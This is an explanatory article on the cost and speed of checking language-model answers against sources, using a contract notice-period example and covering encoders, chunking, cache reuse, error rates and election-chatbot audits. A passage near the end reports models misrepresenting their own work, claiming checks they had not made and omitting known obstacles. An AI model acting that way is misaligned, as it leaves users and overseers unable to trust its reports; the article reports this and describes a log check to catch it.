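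A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based tool called bibtex-updater settled 882 of 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also search. Together they caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. If 2% of references were bad, about 35% of flags would be right. Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the test and treat the result as an upper bound.

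They conclude that a low false-positive rate matters most when errors are rare and reviewers are few, as when a conference screens all its submissions. A high-recall checker is worth using when errors are common, when missing one would do great harm, or when someone will review the flags anyway. In a chat product, no one reviews a flag before the user sees it, so its needs are closer to the conference's than to those of an author checking a draft.

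### Reusing checked answers

The fastest option is to reuse an earlier check. A product can store an answer with its verdict and return both when someone asks a similar question, though the facts may have changed since the check.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) measured how often this happens with FreshCache, a system that estimates whether a stored answer is still safe to use. An error counted as stale when the reused answer was wrong and a fresh search would have got it right. In one test, 29.2% of reused answers had stale errors. Overall accuracy was still 95.5%, which implies that the system reused at most about 15% of its answers. On another test set, DailyQA, a rule-based version reused answers for 25.1% of questions, with a stale-error rate of 16.3%. A version that learned its rule from data reused almost nothing in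 one test.

Asking a website whether a page has changed is of limited use as a safeguard. Only 11.3% of such requests got the short reply that the page was unchanged, and most of the others got the whole page again.

Reusing a verdict is safer when the source is a contract, because a contract changes only when someone amends it. The system can store each verdict with the exact claim and the document version, then stop using that verdict after an amendment. But reuse also repeats the checker's mistakes. If the checker once accepted the wrong notice period, the system will give that wrong answer, marked as checked, to everyone who later asks about the notice period in that contract.

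## What happens to the check when the source is very long?

A fast checker may judge an answer after reading only part of its source. Models that write answers can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, while many encoder checkers accept about 8,000 and drop the rest without warning. A newer encoder can read a 24,000-token document in under a tenth of a second, but it missed nearly half of the errors in its developers' own test, so accuracy is now a bigger problem than delay.

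### A clause outside the checker's view

*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that contracts are usually 15,000 to 30,000 tokens long and clinical trial reports 20,000 to 50,000. Some regulatory filings exceed 100,000. Suppose the contract in our example has 24,000 tokens, and the clause that sets the notice period at 60 days begins at token 15,000. The answering model reads the whole contract. A checker with a limit of 8,192 tokens also needs room for the question and the answer, so it reads only about the first 7,800 tokens of the contract and never reaches the clause.

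If the answer wrongly gives 30 days, nothing in the visible text contradicts it, and an early clause about paying invoices within 30 days may seem to support it. If the answer correctly gives 60 days, the checker may flag it because the visible text never mentions 60 days. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, had this kind of false alarm while building a test set of answers about program code. Correct answers often used functions defined in other files, and these looked invented when the source was cut short. They fixed this by adding the missing definitions to the source.

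The verdict doesn't show that the checker read only a third of the document. A developer can count the tokens beforehand and mark the answer as unchecked if the source doesn't fit. According to vLLM, HaluGate already adds a warning header to factual answers that have no source, and it should also add one when the checker has read only part of the source.

### How the cost of reading grows

A language model does two kinds of work on its input, as Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Activated LoRA*. Some layers process each token separately, so twice as much text means twice as much work. Attention layers compare tokens with one another, so twice as much text means about four times as much work. For *n* thousand tokens, the reading time is roughly

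*a* × *n* + *b* × *n*²

The timings from Liu and colleagues fit this formula well. Their encoder took 10.9 milliseconds per document at 8,000 tokens and 32 milliseconds at 16,000, which gives *a* = 0.73 and *b* = 0.08. With these values, the formula predicts 63 milliseconds at 24,000 tokens, which matches the measured time. The quadratic part accounts for just under half of the time at 8,000 tokens and nearly three quarters at 24,000. A 100,000-token filing would take about 0.9 seconds if the encoder could accept one, which is short enough for typed chat.

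HaluGate's detector takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000, so four times as much text takes 2.9 times as long. vLLM describes this growth as linear, but two timings are too few to confirm that. If it is linear, the detector takes a fixed 45 milliseconds plus 20 for every 1,000 tokens. Checking the contract would then take about half a second, which is fast enough even for a voice call. HaluGate runs without a graphics processor, which probably explains why it is about ten times slower at 16,000 tokens than the encoder from Liu and colleagues.

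### An encoder that reads 32,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues started from an encoder with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Encoders of this type record word order by rotating each token's numbers through an angle that depends on its position, so attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Texts longer than those used in training produce angles that the encoder was not trained on. Liu and colleagues therefore slowed the slower rotations by a constant factor. With a factor of 4, two tokens 32,000 positions apart differ in those rotations by the same angle as tokens 8,000 positions apart did before.

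The encoder then needed more training, which can do harm. The usual exercise is to hide words and have the encoder guess them, but nearby words are often enough for a good guess, so the encoder gradually stops using distant text. Liu and colleagues therefore hid words in the second half of a document that also appeared in the first half. In their example, the opening text says that the space shuttle Discovery launched the Hubble telescope, and the encoder has to fill in the shuttle's name thousands of tokens later. They also penalised changes to weights that mattered to the original encoder:

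loss = guessing loss + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's new value, θᵢ\* its original value and *F*ᵢ a measure of its importance. The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Finally, they trained the encoder to label an answer's tokens, as LettuceDetect does. Giving extra weight to the rare unsupported tokens made the encoder flag too much. So did adding training sets in which 89% to 100% of the answers contained hallucinations, compared with 43% in RAGTruth.

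No existing test required a checker to read long documents, so Liu and colleagues made one from stories, magazine articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote answers about these documents, and the researchers used prompts to insert errors into half the answers. The test set had 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens.

| Measure | Checker limited to 8,000 tokens | Checker limited to 32,000 tokens |
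|---|---|---|
| Recall, long documents | 6% | 55% |
| F1, long documents | 10% | 50% |
| F1 on tokens, short documents (RAGTruth) | 62% | 53% |
| F1 on whole answers, short documents (RAGTruth) | 79% | 77% |

The longer limit clearly helped, but the new checker is still weak. It missed 45% of the errors, and its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of what it flagged was not an error.

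The 6% recall of the shorter checker is also suspiciously low. A checker should flag a claim when it finds no support for it, so hiding part of the source should often produce more flags. The recall may be low because the input puts the source first and the answer last. Software that simply cuts the input at 8,000 tokens would remove the answer, leaving the checker nothing to flag. The limit affected 95% of the examples, and a checker that saw the answer in only the other 5% would have about this recall. Liu and colleagues don't report how they shortened the input. They argue that splitting a document into pieces fails too, but they didn't test it against their encoder.

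The checker may score below 55% on real errors, since an inserted error can look odd even without the source. Running the checker on the answers alone would show how much of its score comes from such clues, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

They separately tested whether the encoder could recover a hidden word from distant text. After ordinary training, its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 1,000 tokens. Their method kept it reliable up to about 2,000 tokens, but it still performed poorly from about 4,000. In the contract, the notice clause is 9,000 tokens from the answer. Recovering a hidden word is a different task from checking an answer, so the encoder may still detect the wrong notice period. But a 32,000-token limit doesn't guarantee that the encoder can use all that text.

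Some of the accuracy lost on short documents may come from the encoder's size. The new encoder was compared with the larger LettuceDetect, but its 22 layers match the smaller version, which had an F1 of 75% on whole answers.

The encoder's strongest result is its speed. At 24,000 tokens it averaged 63 milliseconds per document, but the documents were processed in batches, so that figure doesn't directly measure how long one user would wait. Processing one document at a time, it handled 15 a second, or about 67 milliseconds each. Liu and colleagues don't name the processor.

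#### Stopping early

The encoder can also stop before its last layer. Liu and colleagues attached small classifiers to some middle layers and trained them to reproduce the full model's labels.

| Stop after layer | F1 on whole answers, validation set | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (full model) | 95.5% | none |
| 16 | 92.8% | 1.4× |
| 11 | 81.2% | 2.0× |
| 6 | 48.2% | 3.3–3.9× |

Stopping at layer 16 cuts the checking time at 24,000 tokens from 63 to 47 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice the difference, but the same hardware could check 21 documents a second instead of 15. In Liu and colleagues' timings, the speedup is about 1.4 times at 512 tokens and 1.3 times at 24,000, although they write that it grows with document length. The validation set was much easier than their other tests, so stopping early could reduce accuracy more on long documents.

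A small generative model is another way to process more text. Kovács and colleagues trained one with 2 billion parameters and a 32,768-token limit to list the unsupported passages in an answer. Its F1 on passages was 69% across their whole test set, compared with 64% for an encoder trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The generative model is more than six times larger, so its higher score may not be due to the longer limit. Kovács and colleagues don't report how long the model takes to check an answer.

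### Splitting the source

A developer can keep a short-context checker and give it the contract in four pieces of about 6,000 tokens each. This takes less computing than one long pass because attention compares tokens only within each piece. By the formula above, the four passes take about 29 milliseconds in total, compared with 63 for a single pass.

The verdicts from the separate pieces are hard to combine. A claim supported by one piece will usually look unsupported when checked against the other three, so the system has to accept a claim if any piece supports it. But then the 30-day term in the payment clause could lead it to accept 30 days as the notice period. An entailment model can report contradictions separately from missing support, but it may report that a correct 60-day notice period contradicts the 30-day payment term.

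Splitting also fails when the evidence is spread out. Suppose the termination clause requires notice "equal to the Notice Period", and a definitions section thousands of tokens earlier sets that period at 60 days. Neither passage alone supports the claim that a customer must give 60 days' notice.

In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) measured this effect in systems that filter retrieved passages before a model answers. An entailment model scored each passage on whether it supported a statement built from the question. When one passage contained all the evidence, the scores separated useful passages from irrelevant ones with an AUC of 0.93. On three sets of questions that needed several passages, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.64. Even with the threshold lowered to 10%, the filter rejected 84% of the passages that contained the answer.

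In another test, the statement included the correct answer, which makes the task closer to checking a claim. Scoring two passages together raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.88. The entailment model's average probability that the statement was supported was 10% when given one necessary passage and 56% when given both. It was only 13% when given one necessary passage and an irrelevant one, even though that pair was longer than the correct pair, so the improvement did not come from the extra length.

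Testing every pair of passages would be slow, so Kumar's method picks the passage most similar to the question and pairs it with each of the others. With ten candidates, this takes nine comparisons instead of 45. The passage it picked was a necessary one 92% of the time. The method still handles only two passages at a time.

#### Checking at several scales

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid choosing a single size for the pieces. Their system, HallDetect, has a language model split the answer into claims. It then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, 31 in all, and an entailment model compares each claim with every piece. A claim's score is

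highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two values can come from different pieces. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole answer.

HallDetect beat other methods that ran on similar hardware on three of four test sets, but the main test set contained news articles of only 700 to 800 words. With a longer source, the number of pieces stays the same and each piece gets longer. For the contract, the smallest pieces would be 1,500 tokens long and the largest would be the entire document, which brings back the original problem. Taking the highest contradiction score is also risky with so many comparisons. If each of the 31 comparisons independently had a 1% chance of producing a false contradiction, 27% of correct claims would get at least one.

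#### Local checks, then a global one

RT4CHART, the method from Yu and colleagues that split the free-trial answer into five claims, combines both approaches. A language model first compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence windows of the source. It then checks the claim against the full source, using the most relevant window as a hint if the first step found one. RT4CHART confirms the trial extension in this second step.

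On the 408 more carefully labelled answers, the global step raised recall from 66% to 72% and barely changed precision. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, recall rose from 88% to 92%, but precision fell from 81% to 78%, and F1 stayed at 84.5%. Shrinking the windows from 25 sentences to 15 lowered F1 from 84% to between 74% and 78%, so the windows have to be reasonably large.

Yu and colleagues designed RT4CHART for audits and do not report its delay. With GPT-4o mini, it cost about one cent per answer, but RAGTruth's longest source has only 2,632 tokens, so checking the contract would cost much more. Giving the same model the full source and answer in a single prompt worked almost as well on the 408 answers, with an F1 of 73% against RT4CHART's 78%. The single prompt was far worse at locating the errors (8% against 40%), which matters if the product highlights or rewrites them.

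#### Retrieving evidence for each claim

A system can search the source for the few passages most relevant to a claim instead of reading every piece. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a checker that compares each claim with the five best passages. On a set of claims about Wikipedia, accuracy peaked at 94% with passages of 15 sentences. Passages shorter than five sentences often left out necessary context, and accuracy was slightly lower with passages longer than 15.

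Checking only the passages a search returns greatly reduces the amount of text to read, but the search can miss the right clause. A point's absence from those passages is also weak evidence that it is absent from the whole source. If none of five passages mentions priority support, another one still might.

The table estimates how much of the contract each method would read to check the answer's 23 claims, assuming 30 tokens per sentence. It leaves out the computation needed to split the answer into claims and to search.

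| Method | Passes or model calls | Source tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Short encoder, source cut off | 1 | 7,800 |
| Short encoder, four pieces | 4 | 24,000 |
| Long encoder | 1 | 24,000 |
| Five retrieved passages per claim | 23 | 52,000 |
| RT4CHART | 1,242 | 1.5 million |
| HallDetect | 713 | 2.8 million |

The long encoder and retrieval are the realistic choices for a live product. They can also be combined, with the encoder checking the whole answer and a retrieval-based check covering the most important claims. Each HallDetect pass takes little compute, and the passes can run in parallel, but together they read more than 100 times as many tokens as the long encoder, which is hard to justify for each chat message.

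### Reusing what a model has already read

The answering model has already processed the contract once. During prefill, it stored two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each attention layer so that it wouldn't have to recompute them for every new token. *ForkKV* (2026) describes how a server can keep these numbers and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. This reuse, called prefix caching or prompt caching, shortens the time to first token.

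If the same model checks its own answer, it can reuse the stored computation from reading the contract and process only the checking instructions. A different model can't reuse that computation, but it can read the contract while the first model is still writing. According to Epoch AI's curve, GPT-6.1 Sol takes only about 2.3 seconds to read 50,000 tokens, so the checker could finish the contract before the answer is ready, then read only the answer and give its verdict.

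A checking request should put the source first and the instructions last, so that the model can reuse the blocks it stored when it first read the source. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, explain that vLLM identifies each stored block by the tokens in it and all the tokens before it. If the instructions come first, the stored blocks no longer match and the model has to read the source again.

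Encoder checkers can't reuse stored results for the contract in the same way. A model that writes text reads from left to right, so the numbers it stores for the contract don't depend on the answer that follows. In an encoder, every token can influence every other, so a new answer changes what the encoder computes for the contract.

#### A checker that shares the model's memory

A general-purpose model may be a poor checker without further training. Developers can specialise it with an adapter, but an ordinary adapter's extra weights change the keys and values for the whole input, so the model has to process the source again. Greenewald and colleagues designed Activated LoRA, an adapter that applies its extra weights only after a short marker at the end of the input. Everything before the marker keeps the same keys and values, so the checker can reuse them.

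If *C* tokens are already stored and *N* are new, the work to produce the first token of the verdict grows as

*C* × *N* with reuse, or (*C* + *N*)² without

For the contract and its answer, *C* is about 24,300. With 20 new tokens, the first expression is about 490,000 and the second is about 590 million, some 1,200 times larger. The real gain is smaller because of fixed overhead and the time it takes to write the verdict. Greenewald and colleagues measured 16-token verdicts on models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that reuse made this step up to 35 times faster. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 123 billion parameters on inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, where reuse made the whole step up to 58 times faster and the first token more than 100 times faster.

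These figures compare one adapter with another, so they don't show that the method is faster than a small encoder. Li and colleagues used random text and random adapters, which are fine for measuring speed but can't be used to measure accuracy. Greenewald and colleagues found that Activated LoRA lost little or no accuracy on average. For example, its F1 for judging whether a set of documents can answer a question was 82% on one test and 86% on another, compared with 77% and 86% for ordinary adapters.

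The stored numbers take up a lot of memory. In tests by Li and colleagues, one graphics processor running an 8-billion-parameter model could store them for about 351,000 tokens, enough for 14 contracts of this length. When many long requests arrived at once, numbers for new text overwrote the old ones and the speedup shrank. A checker that usually reuses stored numbers may therefore be much slower when the service is busy.

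### Checks over long conversations

When the source is a long conversation, later messages can make earlier ones out of date. Suppose a customer says early on that the company has a monthly plan, then mentions 200 messages later that it has moved to an annual one. If the assistant gives the notice period for the monthly plan, an ordinary checker can find support for that answer in the early message. To catch the mistake, the checker has to take into account that the later message replaced the earlier one.

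*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that tracks such changes. For each message, a language model identifies what the speaker is doing, such as stating a fact, supporting a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. A conventional program then updates a map that records what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands. To check an answer, the program starts at the matching claim and follows its links. The answer passes only if everything it depends on still stands.

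In one example conversation, a team lead chooses software for editing documents together based on three assumptions, one of which is that plans for long-running documents are still unconfirmed. When those plans are confirmed, the map marks the decision for review but does not mark an unrelated conclusion about access control.

Finding every claim affected by a withdrawn statement took less than half a microsecond, even after 2,000 messages. Replaying the conversation's history took up to 190 microseconds. Neither figure includes the time taken by the language model that builds the map, which does most of the computation. It processed 96,600 tokens to interpret a 6,000-token stream of facts and 494,700 for a 32,000-token stream, more than 15 times the length of the original text in both cases. Sending only the relevant facts with each question, rather than the whole stream, would save as many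 tokens as the model had used after about 16 questions. In a chat, much of the interpretation could happen between messages, although the system would still have to process the latest message before checking the reply.

The map helped five models answer questions about facts that had changed. On simple questions, their accuracy rose from 46% to 95% with ordinary retrieval to 94% to 98% with the map. On questions that required linking several facts, it rose from a range of 4% to 13% to a range of 64% to 74%. The program received the updates in a structured form in these tests, but three of the models did almost as well when GPT-4o extracted the updates from the text. The benefit was smaller in open-ended conversations. When an earlier statement had changed, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.25 out of 1, and when nothing relevant had changed, the map made no significant difference.

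These results measure how well models answer with the map's help, not how often the checker catches a bad answer. The check also assumes that the system has already matched the answer to the right claim in the map, which can be difficult when the wording differs. The model that builds the map can also make mistakes. In a test conversation about a software fault, Claude Sonnet 4 identified what speakers were doing with an F1 of 91%, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 59%. At the four turns where the team's understanding changed most, the scores were 83% and 47%. If the model misses that the customer has changed plans, the program will consistently approve answers that give the old notice period.

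## Do better models and longer context windows remove the need to check?

Newer models make fewer factual errors, and letting a model search before it answers seems to cut errors by nearly half. Errors are still common, though. In October 2026, about one in seven chatbot answers about how to vote was wrong or out of date, even though the chatbots cited web sources. Longer context windows stop a search from missing the right passage, but the model may then overlook that passage among everything else it reads.

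### What else could the time buy?

In typed chat, 2.0 to 3.4 seconds remain after fetching and writing. A developer can use that time to check the answer or to produce a better first draft. Improving the draft has an advantage, because a checker only finds mistakes, and something else then has to fix them.

The table gives rough delays for the contract answer, using the earlier figures of 60 tokens a second and one second per tool call.

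| Use of the time | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Small checker on the finished answer | 0.1–0.5 s |
| One search before writing | 1 s |
| 150 tokens of reasoning | 2.5 s |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 17 s |
| A large model instead of a small, fast one | more than 3 s |

A search and a small check can both fit in the available time, with some left over. Reasoning is harder to fit in because a model can generate only 120 to 200 tokens, or about 90 to 150 words, in 2.0 to 3.4 seconds.

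Published scores often come from much longer reasoning. According to a disclaimer on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Fortune (2026), the scores are the maximum at any effort setting. For an earlier model, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum effort but ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because those cover the vast majority of use. A developer who picks a model by its top score may therefore be judging it by answers that most users would never wait for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes effort levels that let developers trade quality against cost and delay.

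### How often do current models get facts wrong?

OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5 series, now a year old, show the effect of search most clearly. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays the average hallucination rates without web browsing. Aigazine reports two other measures, for which an AI model with web access graded answers to thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

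| Model | Hallucination rate without browsing | Answers with a major error | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 gave flawed answers less often when it could browse, and the last two columns probably come from runs with browsing on. If so, search cut its share of flawed answers from 10.9% to 5.8%, a large improvement for about a second of delay. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 in the first column but worse in the other two, so upgrading a model doesn't guarantee fewer errors in a product that searches.

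Even at an error rate of 0.8% per claim, about 17% of answers with 23 claims would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The measured 5.8% is lower partly because it counts only major errors.

Newer models have improved further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The improvement was greatest at very low delay and reasoning settings. This is the best evidence for paying for a better model, because the user gets a more accurate answer without waiting longer.

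The test probably overstates new models' improvement somewhat, because it consists of questions that earlier models got wrong. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different questions, would still score better. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so developers can't use them to estimate how many errors to expect.

Anthropic reports mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but on factual questions without a source, Claude Mythos 5.1 had a slightly lower net score than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones.

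Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model gets 55 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and the newer one gets 60 right and 21 wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives them nearly equal scores, 40 and 39. But the newer model gives 40% more wrong answers, and if one of them gets a notice period wrong, five extra correct answers elsewhere won't make up for it.

### From memory, with search and from a document

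A suite of tests called FACTS measures these situations separately, although the models it tested are also about a year old. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, and GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps don't exactly measure the effect of search. Even with search, the models missed roughly one question in five or six. Some of the questions they missed from memory were ones they declined to answer, which earns no points but doesn't mislead anyone.

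The grounding test, in which a model must answer from a supplied document, is closest to the contract example. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on it and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, a difference larger than the margins of error. The newer model had the better overall score (68.8% against 62.1%), so a developer who looked only at overall scores would have missed the decline. An answer can also fail the grounding test by not properly addressing the request, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of answers contained a hallucination.

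### What happened when people tested live chatbots?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of chatbots in public use. The largest came from a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder summarised it in a press release, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. They had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

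In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

The choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In an example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

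Anthropic disputes the result for Claude, according to the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If Anthropic is right, the test exaggerates the errors that visitors to Claude's website see. But anyone building a product on the developer interface would get the version the researchers tested, and would have to add the missing safeguards themselves.

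Two other audits found higher rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. The three figures don't show a trend, because Nix's figure includes incomplete answers, which may contain nothing false, and 48% is the highest rate in the review, not the average.

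A checker would have caught only some of these errors, because an answer that copies last year's deadline from an old web page matches its source. To catch the mistake, the system would need to look up the date on the election office's own site. The nonprofit's figure combines wrong and outdated answers, so it doesn't show how many errors a checker could have stopped by comparing each answer with the retrieved page.

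The audit also found that the chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so readers who wanted to check an answer would often have had to do it in English.

### Is it safer to give the model the whole document?

Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts up to a million tokens, enough for 41 contracts of 24,000 tokens each. When the prompt includes the whole contract, no search can miss the termination clause or the definition it depends on, but the model can still fail to use them.

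Experiments from 2025 kept the question the same and added text around the answer. In *NoLiMa*, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked about it in different words. For example, the text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores. Contracts pose the same difficulty when a customer asks about "leaving early" and the clause uses the term "termination for convenience".

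Irrelevant text may hurt performance even when it isn't distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on tasks where the models could find all the relevant information. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, and it fell even when the extra text was only blank space. Performance improved when the models recited the evidence before answering.

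Two studies compared giving models the full text with giving them only selected passages. In *Context Rot* (2025), Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber asked models the same questions about a chat history, first with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and then with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The models did better with the short version. However, the researchers work for Chroma, which sells a database for retrieval, and they had picked out the relevant parts in advance, which a real search can't do reliably. In an earlier comparison, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), Zhuowan Li and colleagues at Google used real searches. The full text gave better answers on average but cost much more.

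These results are compatible. A short input containing the right passage is best, but searches sometimes miss the passage, which is usually worse than including some extra text. The models in all four studies are out of date, and current ones may lose much less accuracy on long inputs. A developer can test this by putting the same clause into contracts of 5,000, 24,000 and 200,000 tokens and asking the same question about each.

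The full document is not always slower either. A straight line through Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-6.1 Sol gives a delay of 1.5 seconds plus 16 milliseconds for every 1,000 tokens of input. If a search takes one second and returns 4,000 tokens, the answer starts after about 2.6 seconds, the same as for a full document of roughly 65,000 tokens. The line is only an approximation, but a 24,000-token contract is well below that length, so reading all of it should be slightly faster than searching it. At 850,000 tokens, reading alone takes longer than the 10 seconds that typed chat allows for the whole answer. (If the user asks a second question about the same document, prompt caching avoids most of the reading.)

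The checker also has more text to process when the source is the full document. A product could therefore answer from the whole contract but check only against the clauses the answer relies on, if it could identify them.

### Do citations written by the model help?

Many assistants now add citations as they write, so a checker can go straight to the cited passage, which can save a lot of reading. Comparing each of the 23 claims with five retrieved passages requires reading about 52,000 tokens of source text. If each claim cites one passage of the same size, the checker reads about 10,000 tokens and doesn't need to search.

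Citations take time to write. Ending each of the 14 sentences with a five-token reference adds 1.2 seconds to the answer. Quoting a 30-token sentence from the contract each time instead adds 7 seconds, which more than doubles the writing time. Quotations are easier to verify, because a text search can confirm within a fraction of a second that the words are in the contract. For typed chat, a sensible compromise is to ask for short references throughout and a quotation only for the figure the user asked about.

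The cited source often doesn't support the statement. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* and found that between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rate for the contract answer is probably lower, because citing clauses in a single contract should be easier than citing the open web and models have improved since the study.

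When a cited passage doesn't support a claim, either the claim is wrong or the model has cited the wrong passage, so the checker still has to search the source text. A cited passage can also support a false claim. Suppose a contract's termination clause sets a notice period of 60 days and an amendment at the end changes it to 90. A checker that reads only the termination clause will wrongly approve an answer of 60 days.

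A product also cannot leave this work to its users. The midterm audit counted 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. At 20 seconds each, checking one answer's citations would take a reader more than three minutes.

### Could a product drop the separate check?

There is a reasonable argument for dropping the checker as models improve. Models' error rates are falling, while the small checkers still miss many errors, especially those made by better models. As errors become rarer, a larger share of a checker's flags are false alarms. With a good enough model, a checker could do more harm by flagging correct answers than good by catching the few wrong ones. A developer with limited money might then get more from a better model and a search than from a checker.

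The argument is weaker where the model has to report its own failures. In one of OpenAI's tests, a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, including by claiming checks it had not made. GPT-6 Astra was a real improvement, but the next release partly reversed it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

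For the contract, such an obstacle might be a file that failed to open. The model could still write a plausible answer from what contracts usually say. A program can catch this by checking in the log whether the file opened and whether the search returned anything, without judging any claims. This check takes almost no time, rarely raises a false alarm and works equally well with any model, so there is little reason to leave it out.

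Whether to check the claims themselves depends on what a mistake would cost. If a share *q* of claims is wrong and a checker catches a share *R* of those errors, a check is worth making when

cost of an undetected error > cost of a check / (*q* × *R*)

where the cost of a check includes the delay and any false alarms. At GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8%, and with a checker that catches 54% of errors, a mistake has to cost about 230 times as much as a check. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the figure rises to about 1,850. On that basis, a product could stop checking film trivia fairly soon. If a check costs the equivalent of one cent, a notice period that could cost the customer €1,000 would still be worth checking at either error rate.
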